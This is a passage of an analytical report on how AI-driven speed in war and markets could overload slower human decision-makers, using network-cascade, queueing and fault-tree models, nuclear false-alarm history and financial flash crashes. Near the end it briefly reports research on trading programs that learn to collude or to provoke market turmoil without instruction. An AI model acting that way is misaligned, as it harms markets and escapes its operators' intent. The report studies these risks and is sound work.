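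Tight coupling and complexity are each manageable alone. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators understand how it can fail, while people at a university, where many parts interact in odd ways, have time to sort out problems. When a system has both properties, operators face failures they do not understand and have no time to study. Perrow doubted that any organisation could prepare for this, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise freely, while tight coupling requires strict procedures and central control. He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

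Scott Sagan tested this view on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Other scholars believed that training, discipline and backup systems could make dangerous work almost perfectly safe, and the nuclear forces seemed to be the best example because they had never started a war by accident. Sagan found so many near-accidents, some caused by the safety measures themselves, that he sided with Perrow. In 1968 a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland. It had been flying there partly to watch over the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from an attack. If it had hit the base, commanders would have lost both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it, and could have mistaken the crash for the start of a war.

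Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, explains the same record more hopefully, crediting conservative engineering and the decision to keep software out of critical NC3 functions. If she is right, careful designers can limit dangerous interactions. But that defence does not cover indirect risk, because software can speed up a conventional war without entering the nuclear system.

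Perrow's account suggests looking for a fast war that uses up the slack between two systems whose connections few people understand. It does not predict how often accidents will happen, and critics have complained that he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise warn that anyone applying Perrow's account to a particular use of AI has to work out which parts interact.

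### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models mathematically how failures spread between two coupled networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Both networks are very large, with random links inside each. Every node depends on one partner in the other network and fails if that partner fails. A node also fails if it is cut off from the main connected group of its own network.

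A shock removes random nodes from one network, and their partners in a second network fail. Those failures cut other nodes there off from the main group, which brings down their partners in the first network, and so on until the losses stop or nothing is left.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the first shock, k the average number of links per node, and M the share still working at the end. In a single network, a node works if it survived and has a link into the working group:

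M = p(1 − e^(−kM))

With two networks, it needs such a link in both:

M = p(1 − e^(−kM))²

If M is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is about pkM. A small working group can therefore persist whenever pk is above 1, and the network shrinks smoothly to nothing as p falls towards 1/k. The right-hand side of the second equation is about pk²M², which is far smaller than M, so a small working group dies out. The system therefore has either a large working group or none, and the change comes at p = 2.4554/k.

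With four links per node, a single network collapses when fewer than 25 per cent of its nodes survive the shock, while the coupled pair collapses when fewer than 61 per cent do. Just above the coupled pair's threshold, about 31 per cent of all nodes still work, and just below it none do. A single network would still have 54 per cent working after the same shock.

The collapse can also be hard to recognise at first. If 60 per cent survive the shock, the equations give a working share of 53 per cent after the first round of failures, then 43, 39, 36 and 34. Each round does less damage than the one before until the eighth, which removes little more than one percentage point, and an operator might reasonably think that the worst was over. After that the losses grow again, and by the fifteenth round nothing works. The collapse takes more rounds when the shock is nearer to the threshold.

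Buldyrev and colleagues did not specify how long these rounds last. Fifteen rounds would give people two and a half hours to step in if each took ten minutes, but only two and a half minutes if each took ten seconds. A model of this kind could represent faster operations as shorter rounds.

They also found that highly connected hubs, which protect a single network against random failures, make a pair of coupled networks more fragile. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node fails.

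Weaker coupling helps in random networks. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only some nodes depend on the other network. They found that below a certain level of dependence the abrupt collapse becomes a gradual decline, though failures still pass back and forth. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, give that level as 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k, which is one half for k = 4. But for networks laid out on a map, where nodes connect only to their neighbours, they found that any coupling leads to an abrupt collapse, and that most of the system may be working normally just before it.

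The result depends heavily on what the links are assumed to do. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) connected a model of the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes, to a communication network. They compared Buldyrev's mechanism with three versions in which electricity followed the laws of physics and the control centre could use the communication links to relieve overloaded lines. Under Buldyrev's mechanism, each added connection made the system weaker. In two of the three physical versions, added connections made it stronger because operators used them to stop the cascade. In the third, more coupling did harm because the failure of a communication node instantly shut down its part of the grid, a design that engineers avoid by installing backup batteries.

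A hotline between two capitals is also a coupling, and it helps for the same reason that Korkali's control links do. The network models therefore support the fairly limited claim that two systems can be much more fragile together than apart if their links carry damage and little else. Nodes in these models either work or fail, so a nuclear command system in which every part works would count as undamaged even if its commander made a bad choice in a hurry.

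### A queue in front of one decision-maker

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with overload more directly. Suppose one leader handles cases one at a time, in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random moments, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average. Then

mean time to a decision = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The mean time to a decision includes both the wait and the handling. A leader who can deal with six cases an hour needs ten minutes for a typical one. If three cases arrive each hour, the mean time to a decision is 20 minutes. If five arrive, the workload rises by two-thirds and the mean time triples to 60 minutes. At five and a half cases an hour it reaches two hours, and at six or more the queue grows for as long as cases keep arriving at that rate.

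Anyone who has worked in a command post will reply that urgent warnings jump the queue. Formulas for this case appear in lecture notes by Virtamo, in *Priority queues*. If the leader always takes urgent cases first but finishes whatever is already in hand,

wait for an urgent case = R / (1 − u)

where R is the average time left on the case in hand, counted as zero when the leader is idle, and u is the share of the leader's time that urgent cases take up. Suppose one case an hour is urgent. With three cases an hour in total, the urgent one takes 16 minutes from arrival to decision. With five it takes 20. Priority has absorbed nearly all the extra load, and the routine cases pay for it with an average of 70 minutes each. If the leader drops everything when a warning comes in, an urgent case takes 12 minutes however long the routine queue is.

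Handling urgent cases first therefore works well for a warning that everybody recognises at once, such as a report of incoming missiles. It works less well when a fast war makes most cases urgent. If four of the five cases each hour are urgent, they mostly wait behind one another, and an urgent case takes 30 minutes on average even if the leader interrupts routine work for it. The approach also assumes that somebody can tell which cases are urgent. News that a radar has stopped transmitting might be the first sign of an attempt to blind the nuclear forces, but if an aide files it as battle damage, it waits with the routine cases for about an hour before the leader looks at it.

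AI might shorten a queue of work as well as lengthen it. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which people do some tasks by hand and review AI's work on the rest. In the model, AI can stabilise an overloaded workflow only if it brings the average demand on human attention below capacity. For example, eight reports an hour at ten minutes each need 80 minutes of one person's attention every hour. If reviewing AI's work takes four minutes a report, the queue becomes stable once AI handles more than about 42 per cent of reports. If review takes eight minutes, the queue keeps growing even when AI handles every report.

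Uneven handling times also lengthen queues, so waits can grow even when the average handling time falls. If reports reach one analyst at random, averaging four an hour, and each takes exactly ten minutes, the mean wait before work starts on a report is ten minutes. If AI cuts nine reports in ten to four minutes, but the tenth contains an error that takes an hour to untangle, the average handling time falls to 9.6 minutes while the mean wait rises to about 35. A decision-support system that is usually quick but occasionally confuses its users could therefore delay them overall.

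Nobody has measured how many cases an hour a president or defence minister can handle, so these figures are illustrations. The model also assumes that the leader gives each case the time it needs, but overloaded people often work faster by checking less. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reviewers who face a high volume of automated work come to trust it too much, and repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex. This can go on unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. An overloaded command might therefore have no queue but make worse decisions, which the formula leaves out.

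### Alarms that outlast the time to check them

Officers eventually trace most false alarms to a cause, such as a faulty chip or an odd reflection, but they need to do so before the time to decide runs out. A common model assumes that an unresolved alarm has the same chance of being resolved in each minute. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved after t minutes is then e^(−t/y), where y is the average time needed to resolve one. If y is five minutes, halving the decision window from 10 minutes to 5 raises the share of alarms still unresolved when the window closes from 14 to 37 per cent.

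| Time left to find the cause | Unresolved if the average is 3.5 minutes | If it is 5 minutes | If it is 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 13 minutes | 2% | 7% | 27% |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 14% | 37% |
| 5 minutes | 24% | 37% | 61% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 67% | 82% |

Only the ratio of t to y matters, where t is the time available and y is the time needed to explain each launch. An opponent fast enough to halve t has the same effect as a flood of launches that doubles y. A sensor or program that halves y can make up for either.

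The number of alarms also matters. Suppose a month-long crisis brings eight alarms, which take an average of five minutes each to resolve. If leaders have 10 minutes to respond to each alarm, the chance that at least one remains unresolved when time runs out is 69 per cent. If they have 5 minutes, it is 97 per cent. An unresolved alarm need not lead to a launch, since a leader can still decide to wait, but the leader has to choose without knowing whether the alarm is false.

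*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses the same formula and lists its exponential shape among the assumptions that rest more on mathematical reasoning than on data. This shape implies that an alarm still unexplained after ten minutes is as likely to be cleared up in the next minute as a new alarm is. Real alarms are probably a mixture of simple faults that officers explain quickly and strange ones that take much longer. For the strange ones, a few more minutes would help less than the table suggests.

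### A fault tree for war by mistake

Engineers estimate the risk of a rare disaster with a *fault tree*. They put the disaster at the top and work down through the events that could lead to it. When several events must all happen, they multiply the probabilities, and when any one would be enough, they add the rates. Barrett and colleagues built such a tree for what they call inadvertent nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. In SIPRI's terms, this would be accidental escalation.

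Barrett and colleagues base their tree on the American warning procedure. A signal from one kind of sensor leads to a first conference of officers. If a second kind of sensor supports it, they hold a threat assessment conference. If confidence is high, a missile attack conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch. In calm periods both kinds of sensor must agree. In a crisis, Barrett and colleagues assume, evidence from one may be enough, and a first-level alarm not resolved in time can count as a sign of attack.

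In 10,000 runs of the model, with inputs drawn from ranges, the mean chance of a mistaken launch was 0.02 a year and the median was 0.009. Ninety percent of the results lay between 0.0002 and 0.07, a 350-fold range. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 0.01 and the median to 0.003.

| Input | Value in the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First-level alarms a year | 43 to 255 | American counts, 1977–1983 |
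| Second-level alarms a year | 0 or 2 | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| Average minutes to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6, most likely 3.5 | Studies from the 1980s |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis starting in a year | 0 to 6 per cent, most likely 2 | Extrapolated from the Cold War, mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader in a crisis launches on a serious false alarm | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent | No data |

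Only the first two rows are measurements. They come from one country over seven years, and Barrett and colleagues apply them to Russia as well. The last row reflects a lack of knowledge, since it gives equal weight to a leader who always launches and one who never does. Barrett and colleagues suspect that such wide ranges push the estimate up, while the failures missing from their tree push it down. They therefore ask readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

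The only check of the model against history is weak. The warning systems it describes had existed for 37 years without a mistaken launch, which rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a yearly chance of such a launch above about 8 per cent. The model's estimate is below that limit, but an estimate one-tenth as large would be too.

Decision time is one of the inputs that most affect the spread of the results. In Barrett and colleagues' appendix, the most likely window for an American president facing a long-range missile in a crisis is about 20 minutes. If alarms take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve, only about one in 300 would still be unresolved by then. For a missile from a nearby submarine, the window is a little over 3 minutes, and 40 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved. A Russian leader has effectively no time in the submarine case.

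This is why the model's risk estimate changes so much when submarines move. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 a year. In the version where only crises are dangerous, it would fall to a tenth of its original value. No other result in the literature comes as close to estimating the effect of extra minutes, though the calculation assumes that those minutes change only how many alarms officers resolve.

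The tree has no branch for a conventional war or for AI. The chance of a crisis is an input with a fixed range, which Barrett and colleagues note ignores what either side does to escalate or calm the situation. A fast war could raise several inputs together. More launches would cause more alarms, busier officers would take longer to resolve them, and a frightened leader would be more likely to believe them. If the number of alarms, the share left unresolved and the chance of launching each rose by half, the risk from unresolved alarms would more than triple. The published model varies such inputs independently, so it would rarely draw high values for all of them at once.

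### What experts and forecasters estimate

Other estimates rely more openly on judgment. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, put the failure rate of nuclear deterrence between the United States and Russia at around 1 per cent a year. That is close to the median in the fault tree, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because Hellman's figure covers every route to war and does not use false-alarm rates. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman defends the method as a way of finding paths to nuclear use that people would otherwise miss, but concedes that it is hard to transfer from power stations and spaceflight to deterrence.

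Survey estimates vary more widely. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked national security experts how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and the most common was about 5 per cent. The survey is weak evidence about war between states, because 79 per cent of respondents expected terrorists to be the attackers. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median among people with a strong record in forecasting was 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, these two estimates are about one in 400 and one in 2,000 a year. Barrett's mean of one in fifty is far higher, but it counts any launch on a false warning, including one that kills fewer people.

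Forecasters can take the possibility of a fast war into account, but a single percentage does not show how much of the risk they attribute to AI, or whether they considered AI at all. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* describes estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war as based largely on intuition. Governments may not do much better. RAND analysts used simple fault trees to trace three ways in which misinterpretation could lead to a nuclear strike, and they found no method that the United States consistently used to assess this risk.

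*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) comes closer to the kind of model that indirect risk requires. It sets out 14 scenarios, which differ partly in whether a conventional war or some other crisis comes before the nuclear attack. It also includes a dataset of 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. The model can therefore include an accelerated conventional war, but it has no variable for the war's pace, and Baum and colleagues offered their dataset as a first step towards a probability.

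### Charts of AI risk across domains

Recent work on catastrophic risk from AI has the opposite gap, since it includes AI but has no numbers. Chin draws a separate chain from hazard to harm for each of six risks and uses Perrow's theory to separate straightforward chains from those with feedback and cascades, but assigns no probabilities. In the geopolitical chain, the nearest to indirect risk, any event could set off a war. That is realistic, but it gives a modeller no specific event to count.

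Sienicki and Sienicki include military escalation among their pathways and observe that automation can shorten the time for verification and political judgment. They also discuss compound failure, in which trouble in one domain weakens the institutions that would deal with trouble in another. They write the total expected loss as

expected loss = E[g(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ; D)]

where each X is a disturbance in one domain, D stands for the dependencies between domains and the ways people respond, and g turns all of this into a loss. The effect of a fast war on a nuclear decision would belong in D. The formula is a reminder that analysts cannot assess each domain alone and then add up the results, because a disturbance in one may change the losses in another. But Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify g or D for any real case. They do compare how quickly AI systems change with how quickly people can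 respond, but the speed in question is that of new AI capabilities, not of the wars or markets in which people use them.

None of these models contains a term for AI speed in another domain. Adding one to the fault tree would not be difficult mathematically, since the tree already includes the alarm rate, the resolution time and the decision window. But a modeller would need to know how each changes with the tempo of a conventional war, for example from records of how long officers took to explain alarms in busy and quiet weeks. Those records are not public, and in 2013 Barrett and colleagues reported that the North American warning command had not released even its yearly count of false alarms since the mid-1980s.

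## Flash crashes and digital bank runs

Outsiders cannot see how long military officers take to explain an alarm, but markets leave detailed records. Exchanges log orders to the millisecond, so researchers can trace a shock from one market to the next and study how people responded. None of the best-known episodes involved today's kind of AI. The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash followed fixed rules, and the customers who rushed to withdraw deposits from Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 were mostly people moving their companies' money. These records show the effects of speed, and they apply to AI only so far as AI produces the same kind of speed.

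### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the standard account of the crash, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000, and all traded on one exchange in Chicago. SPY, a fund that trades on the stock exchanges like a share, follows the same index, so investors treat the two as near substitutes.

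Worries about European government debt had made traders nervous that day, and buyers were already scarce. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, said in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The company had made a sale of this size before, using a mix of manual trading and more cautious programs, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time they took about 20 minutes.

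The 9 per cent rule was reasonable as long as high volume meant plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and hold very little, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. The regulators found that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, such firms traded 27,000 contracts among themselves, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Under the rule, that extra volume allowed the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

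By 2:40 there were orders to buy only 15,000 contracts, and about five minutes later roughly 1,000. The price fell nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. Other traders saw that the futures had become cheap compared with the shares, so they bought E-minis and sold SPY or the individual shares at the same time. This is *arbitrage*, which normally keeps prices in two markets in line. Here it spread the selling pressure from Chicago to the stock exchanges, and by Berman's account the fall in prices took a few minutes to reach them.

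At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, because orders waiting to sell automatically would have pushed the price beyond a preset range. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb.

The worst disorder in individual shares came after that. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

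Berman's team interviewed the firms that had stopped buying shares. The firms mostly described confusion, not the technical exchange rules the team had expected. Prices had moved so fast that the firms' own automatic limits had tripped, and they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or came from a fault in the data. Faulty data would have made trading unsafe, and they had little desire to trade even if the prices were real. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23 per cent at one point, and Berman could not understand why nobody in the market would put up $25 million to buy them. A minute later they were down 36 per cent, and over the next five minutes they rose by more than 25 per cent.

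The episode supports all three claims needed to argue for indirect risk. Futures trading sped up, the disturbance reached the share market within minutes, and firms there made choices they probably would not have made with an hour to check their data. But share trading was itself fast and automated, so it is a poor stand-in for a coupled system that runs at human speed. The slow institutions played no part during the event. A computer triggered the pause, and the SEC needed until mid-August just to combine that afternoon's share orders in a single database.

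### Quarrels over the cause

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton call high-frequency trading algorithms the "primary drivers" of the crash, which goes further than the evidence. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records of every account that traded the E-mini to compare the day of the crash with the three days before it. Second by second, the fastest firms reacted to price changes in the same way on all four days, but the slower intermediaries changed their behaviour when prices fell. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 for long.

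Berman rejected both popular views. The SEC and CFTC staff found no sign that high-frequency traders had directly caused the collapse, but these traders had not steadied the market either. In shares, 17 such firms accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the dollar volume, about as much as on other days, and they took as much liquidity (the supply of orders for others to trade against) as they provided. They sold as prices fell and traded much less after 2:45. A crash of this kind can happen even when each program does what its owner intended, as with the railway timetables of 1914.

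Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen offer a different explanation. They found that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY had broken down before the worst of the fall, so sellers in Chicago could no longer reach buyers in New York. At the widest point, according to Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* in INSEAD Knowledge, E-minis were on offer for over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. He and Menkveld estimate that trading into this isolated market cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. In their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, they describe their evidence for the mechanism as suggestive. If they are right, the link between the markets did harm first by spreading the selling and then by failing, which cut sellers off from buyers. The link resembles the control links in Korkali's model of the Polish grid, which prevented more damage than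 they spread.

Prosecutors also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London. He had been creating a false impression of supply by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called *spoofing*. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program modified its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash. The orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all E-mini sell orders until he cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall. Sarao admitted in a settlement that he had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that his help in identifying other cheats kept him out of prison.

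In a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao could have caused the crash. They examined every order and found that imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao's orders were, had little or no effect on later prices. They favored the regulators' explanation that a nervous market and one badly executed sale caused the crash.

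Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the fall. Public reports of SPY trades had been arriving with growing delays since the crash began, so some investors were looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label these reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The researchers could not say whether the late reports had frightened traders away or were just a by-product of heavy trading, and they allowed that the pause might have been necessary but not enough to end the fall. Six years of work on a nearly complete record of orders had not settled what started the crash or what stopped it, and anyone trying to explain an escalation between two armies would have far less evidence.

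### Treasuries, a false tweet and the pound

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and then rebounded, all between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. The yield's range over the whole day was larger than on all but three days since 1998, and each of those three had a major policy announcement. A joint staff report by the U.S. Treasury and four other agencies (2015) found no single cause and no important news at the time. Trading volume was at a record high. High-speed firms offered smaller quantities, bank dealers for a while offered almost no bonds for sale, and a surge of cancelled orders had slowed the futures exchange's computers just before the swing.

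Bonds and the futures on them stayed closely linked throughout, so the prices of both swung and reversed together. The staff did not report that this swing forced an official to act within those 12 minutes. They wondered whether better trading conditions on ordinary days might come with a greater risk of rare and severe breakdowns.

The hacking of the Associated Press on 23 April 2013 is closer to a false alarm. Someone used the news agency's Twitter account to announce two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The message appeared at 1:07 p.m. and 50 seconds (Fortune, 2013). The first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds later, according to Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex. Because that is slow for such firms' programs, he concluded that people had made the first trades and the algorithms had joined in. The fall briefly erased $136.5 billion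 from the value of the S&P 500, according to a Reuters estimate cited by the Californian broadcaster KQED. The message also moved government bonds, the yen and the euro (Carrier Management, 2013).

The false report spread from a news feed to at least three kinds of market in about a minute or two, and prices recovered within minutes, after the agency and the White House had denied it. Checking was quick because the White House could see for itself whether the report was true, whereas an officer looking at a faint radar track has nobody comparable to ask. People in those markets also did not have to take any irreversible step.

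Early on 7 October 2016, Asian time, the pound lost about 9 per cent against the dollar and quickly regained much of it. CFTC chairman Timothy Massad described a fall of six per cent in about 30 seconds (*Remarks of Chairman Timothy Massad before the Conference on the Evolving Structure*). In *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a working group at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, blamed several factors. Few people were trading at that hour, and some of them were less experienced and poor at judging which algorithms suited such a thin market. Banks that had sold currency options had to sell pounds to protect themselves, and falling prices triggered automatic sales.

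In *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the disturbance began in the spot market, where traders exchange currency directly, and spread to the market for privately negotiated currency derivatives. Derivatives dealers base their prices on the spot market. As the derivatives market seized up, spot traders found it harder to offset their risks, so trading in the spot market dried up further. The authority estimated that this feedback made it 12 per cent harder to trade in the spot market. This is a rare measurement of how much a link between markets adds to the original shock, and the addition was modest.

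The futures exchange's automatic pause in sterling trading, a safety measure, may also have made matters worse. Some dealers in the much larger spot market are thought to use futures prices as a guide to their own. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that losing this guide may have made them trade less, although it is hard to know how much weight to give the idea. Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, said when the BIS released its report that no systemically important firm had suffered material losses and that spillovers to other markets had been very limited.

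### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

In all of these crashes, prices recovered before officials had to act. A bank run does not reverse by itself, so supervisors have to act before the bank runs out of cash, and in March 2023 they had about two days.

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of thousands of technology start-ups and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise new capital. Venture capitalists advised the companies they had invested in to move their money, and on Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, and California's regulator closed it that morning.

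Jonathan Rose of the Federal Reserve compared earlier runs in *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023):

| Bank | Share of deposits lost | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 10% | 16 days |
| Signature Bank, 2023 | 20% | 1 day |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 25%, with another 62% due to leave the next day | 1 day |

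At Washington Mutual's pace, Silicon Valley Bank would have taken about 40 days to lose the deposits it lost that Thursday, and at Continental's pace a little over eight. This left much less time to respond, while the steps around the decision took as long as ever. The bank owned securities that it could have exchanged for cash at the Federal Reserve, but it had pledged few of them in advance, had not tested the arrangement during 2022, and could not move the rest across in time. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, normally spends weeks or months preparing a sale, then closes the bank on a Friday evening with a buyer ready.

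This time the FDIC looked for a buyer over the weekend. Its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, told Congress that it received two bids, one that the bidder's board had not approved and one that would have cost more than a liquidation. On Sunday evening, before markets opened in Asia, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day. The law limits insurance to $250,000 per customer, and about nine-tenths of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the limit. To cover them, officials had to invoke an exception for threats to the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve also set up a new lending programme for other banks.

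The run did force slower institutions to decide early, but it is harder to show that they decided badly. The guarantee stopped the panic at most banks, and two weeks later First Citizens, another American bank, bought most of Silicon Valley Bank. A buyer appeared once there was time to study the books, which suggests that the lost days had mattered. However, the government had already calmed the depositors by then, and the FDIC shared some of First Citizens' risk. The short time for decisions did damage because people had left so much undone before the run, when supervisors had plenty of time. The Federal Reserve's own review, which its vice chair Michael Barr published in April 2023, listed 31 open supervisory findings against the bank and faulted the staff for not pressing it harder.

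Technology's role in the run is less clear than the phrase "digital bank run" implies. Barr's review pointed to social media and to an unusually close-knit set of customers. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that month. Large institutional depositors drove these runs, rather than small customers using their phones. Institutions could already move money electronically in 1984, which made the run on Continental Illinois fast. The main changes by 2023 were that a few thousand depositors could hear the same rumour more quickly, and that more of them held more than the insured amount at one bank.

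### Pension funds and the Bank of England

The Bank of England had less than a day to decide on its intervention in September 2022. British pension schemes had used *liability-driven investment* funds, which borrow to hold more government bonds (gilts) than the schemes' own money could buy. The bonds serve as security for the loans, so when their price falls the funds must provide more collateral. On Friday 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and gilt prices dropped. The funds sold gilts to raise collateral, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands for collateral. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank, told Parliament that the yield on 30-year gilts rose more than twice as much over four days as in any other four-day period since 2000.

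Many small pension schemes invested through shared funds. Their trustees met infrequently and needed days or weeks to approve and send more money, while lenders wanted collateral within a day or so. On the evening of Tuesday 27 September, fund managers told the Bank that some of these funds would probably be worth less than nothing by morning and would have to start winding up and sell still more gilts. The Bank's staff worked through the night, and late the next morning the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day for 13 trading days. The 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank spent £19.3 billion of a possible £65 billion.

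Borrowing set this pace, not computers, through contracts that turned each fall in price into a demand for cash by the next day. The trustees were almost fully a coupled system, since they traded nothing themselves but had to respond to a market that moved ten times faster than their meetings. Their decisions suffered, and many schemes could not act before their fund had sold gilts at terrible prices. The Bank later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced selling. The Bank itself seems to have decided well. It had market data at hand, a tool it had used for years, and the authority to use that tool alone.

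### How far AI now trades

Computers already place most orders in the largest share and currency markets, but nobody publishes a reliable figure for how much of this is AI, because the term covers anything from old statistical methods to language models. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of British financial firms, published in November 2024, 75 per cent said they used AI in some form. More than half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent ran without human involvement, and most had nothing to do with trading. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 uses patents as a rough guide to what is coming. The share of patent applications on algorithmic trading with AI content rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to more than half in each year since 2020.

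Supervisors mainly fear that firms will act alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee argued in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025) that many firms could rely on the same few models or data sources and misjudge the same risk. It also raised the possibility that trading software could learn that turmoil is profitable and try to cause it without being instructed to. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, listed market correlations among the main dangers of AI. A year later it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons criticised British regulators for waiting to see what would happen and asked for stress tests designed around AI.

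Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), expect AI to shorten crises that once took days or weeks to minutes or hours. When a shock comes, each institution decides whether to keep providing money or to run. It does better by staying if the others stay, and by running first if the others run. Software that is good at predicting what its rivals will do should settle on one choice quickly, so AI could calm small disturbances and make big ones more violent. As in Schelling's model of two frightened governments, the outcome changes abruptly at a tipping point. Like Schelling's, the argument is theoretical, since no financial crisis has yet run its course among AI traders.

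There is some evidence that AI would make traders act alike. The IMF found that investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, against less than once a year for most other actively managed share funds, and that some of them traded even more in the panic of March 2020. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, describes a simulated market in which trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs came to trade alike and earned more than competition should have allowed, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. In some versions of the simulation, this happened only because they all learned the same mistaken lesson.

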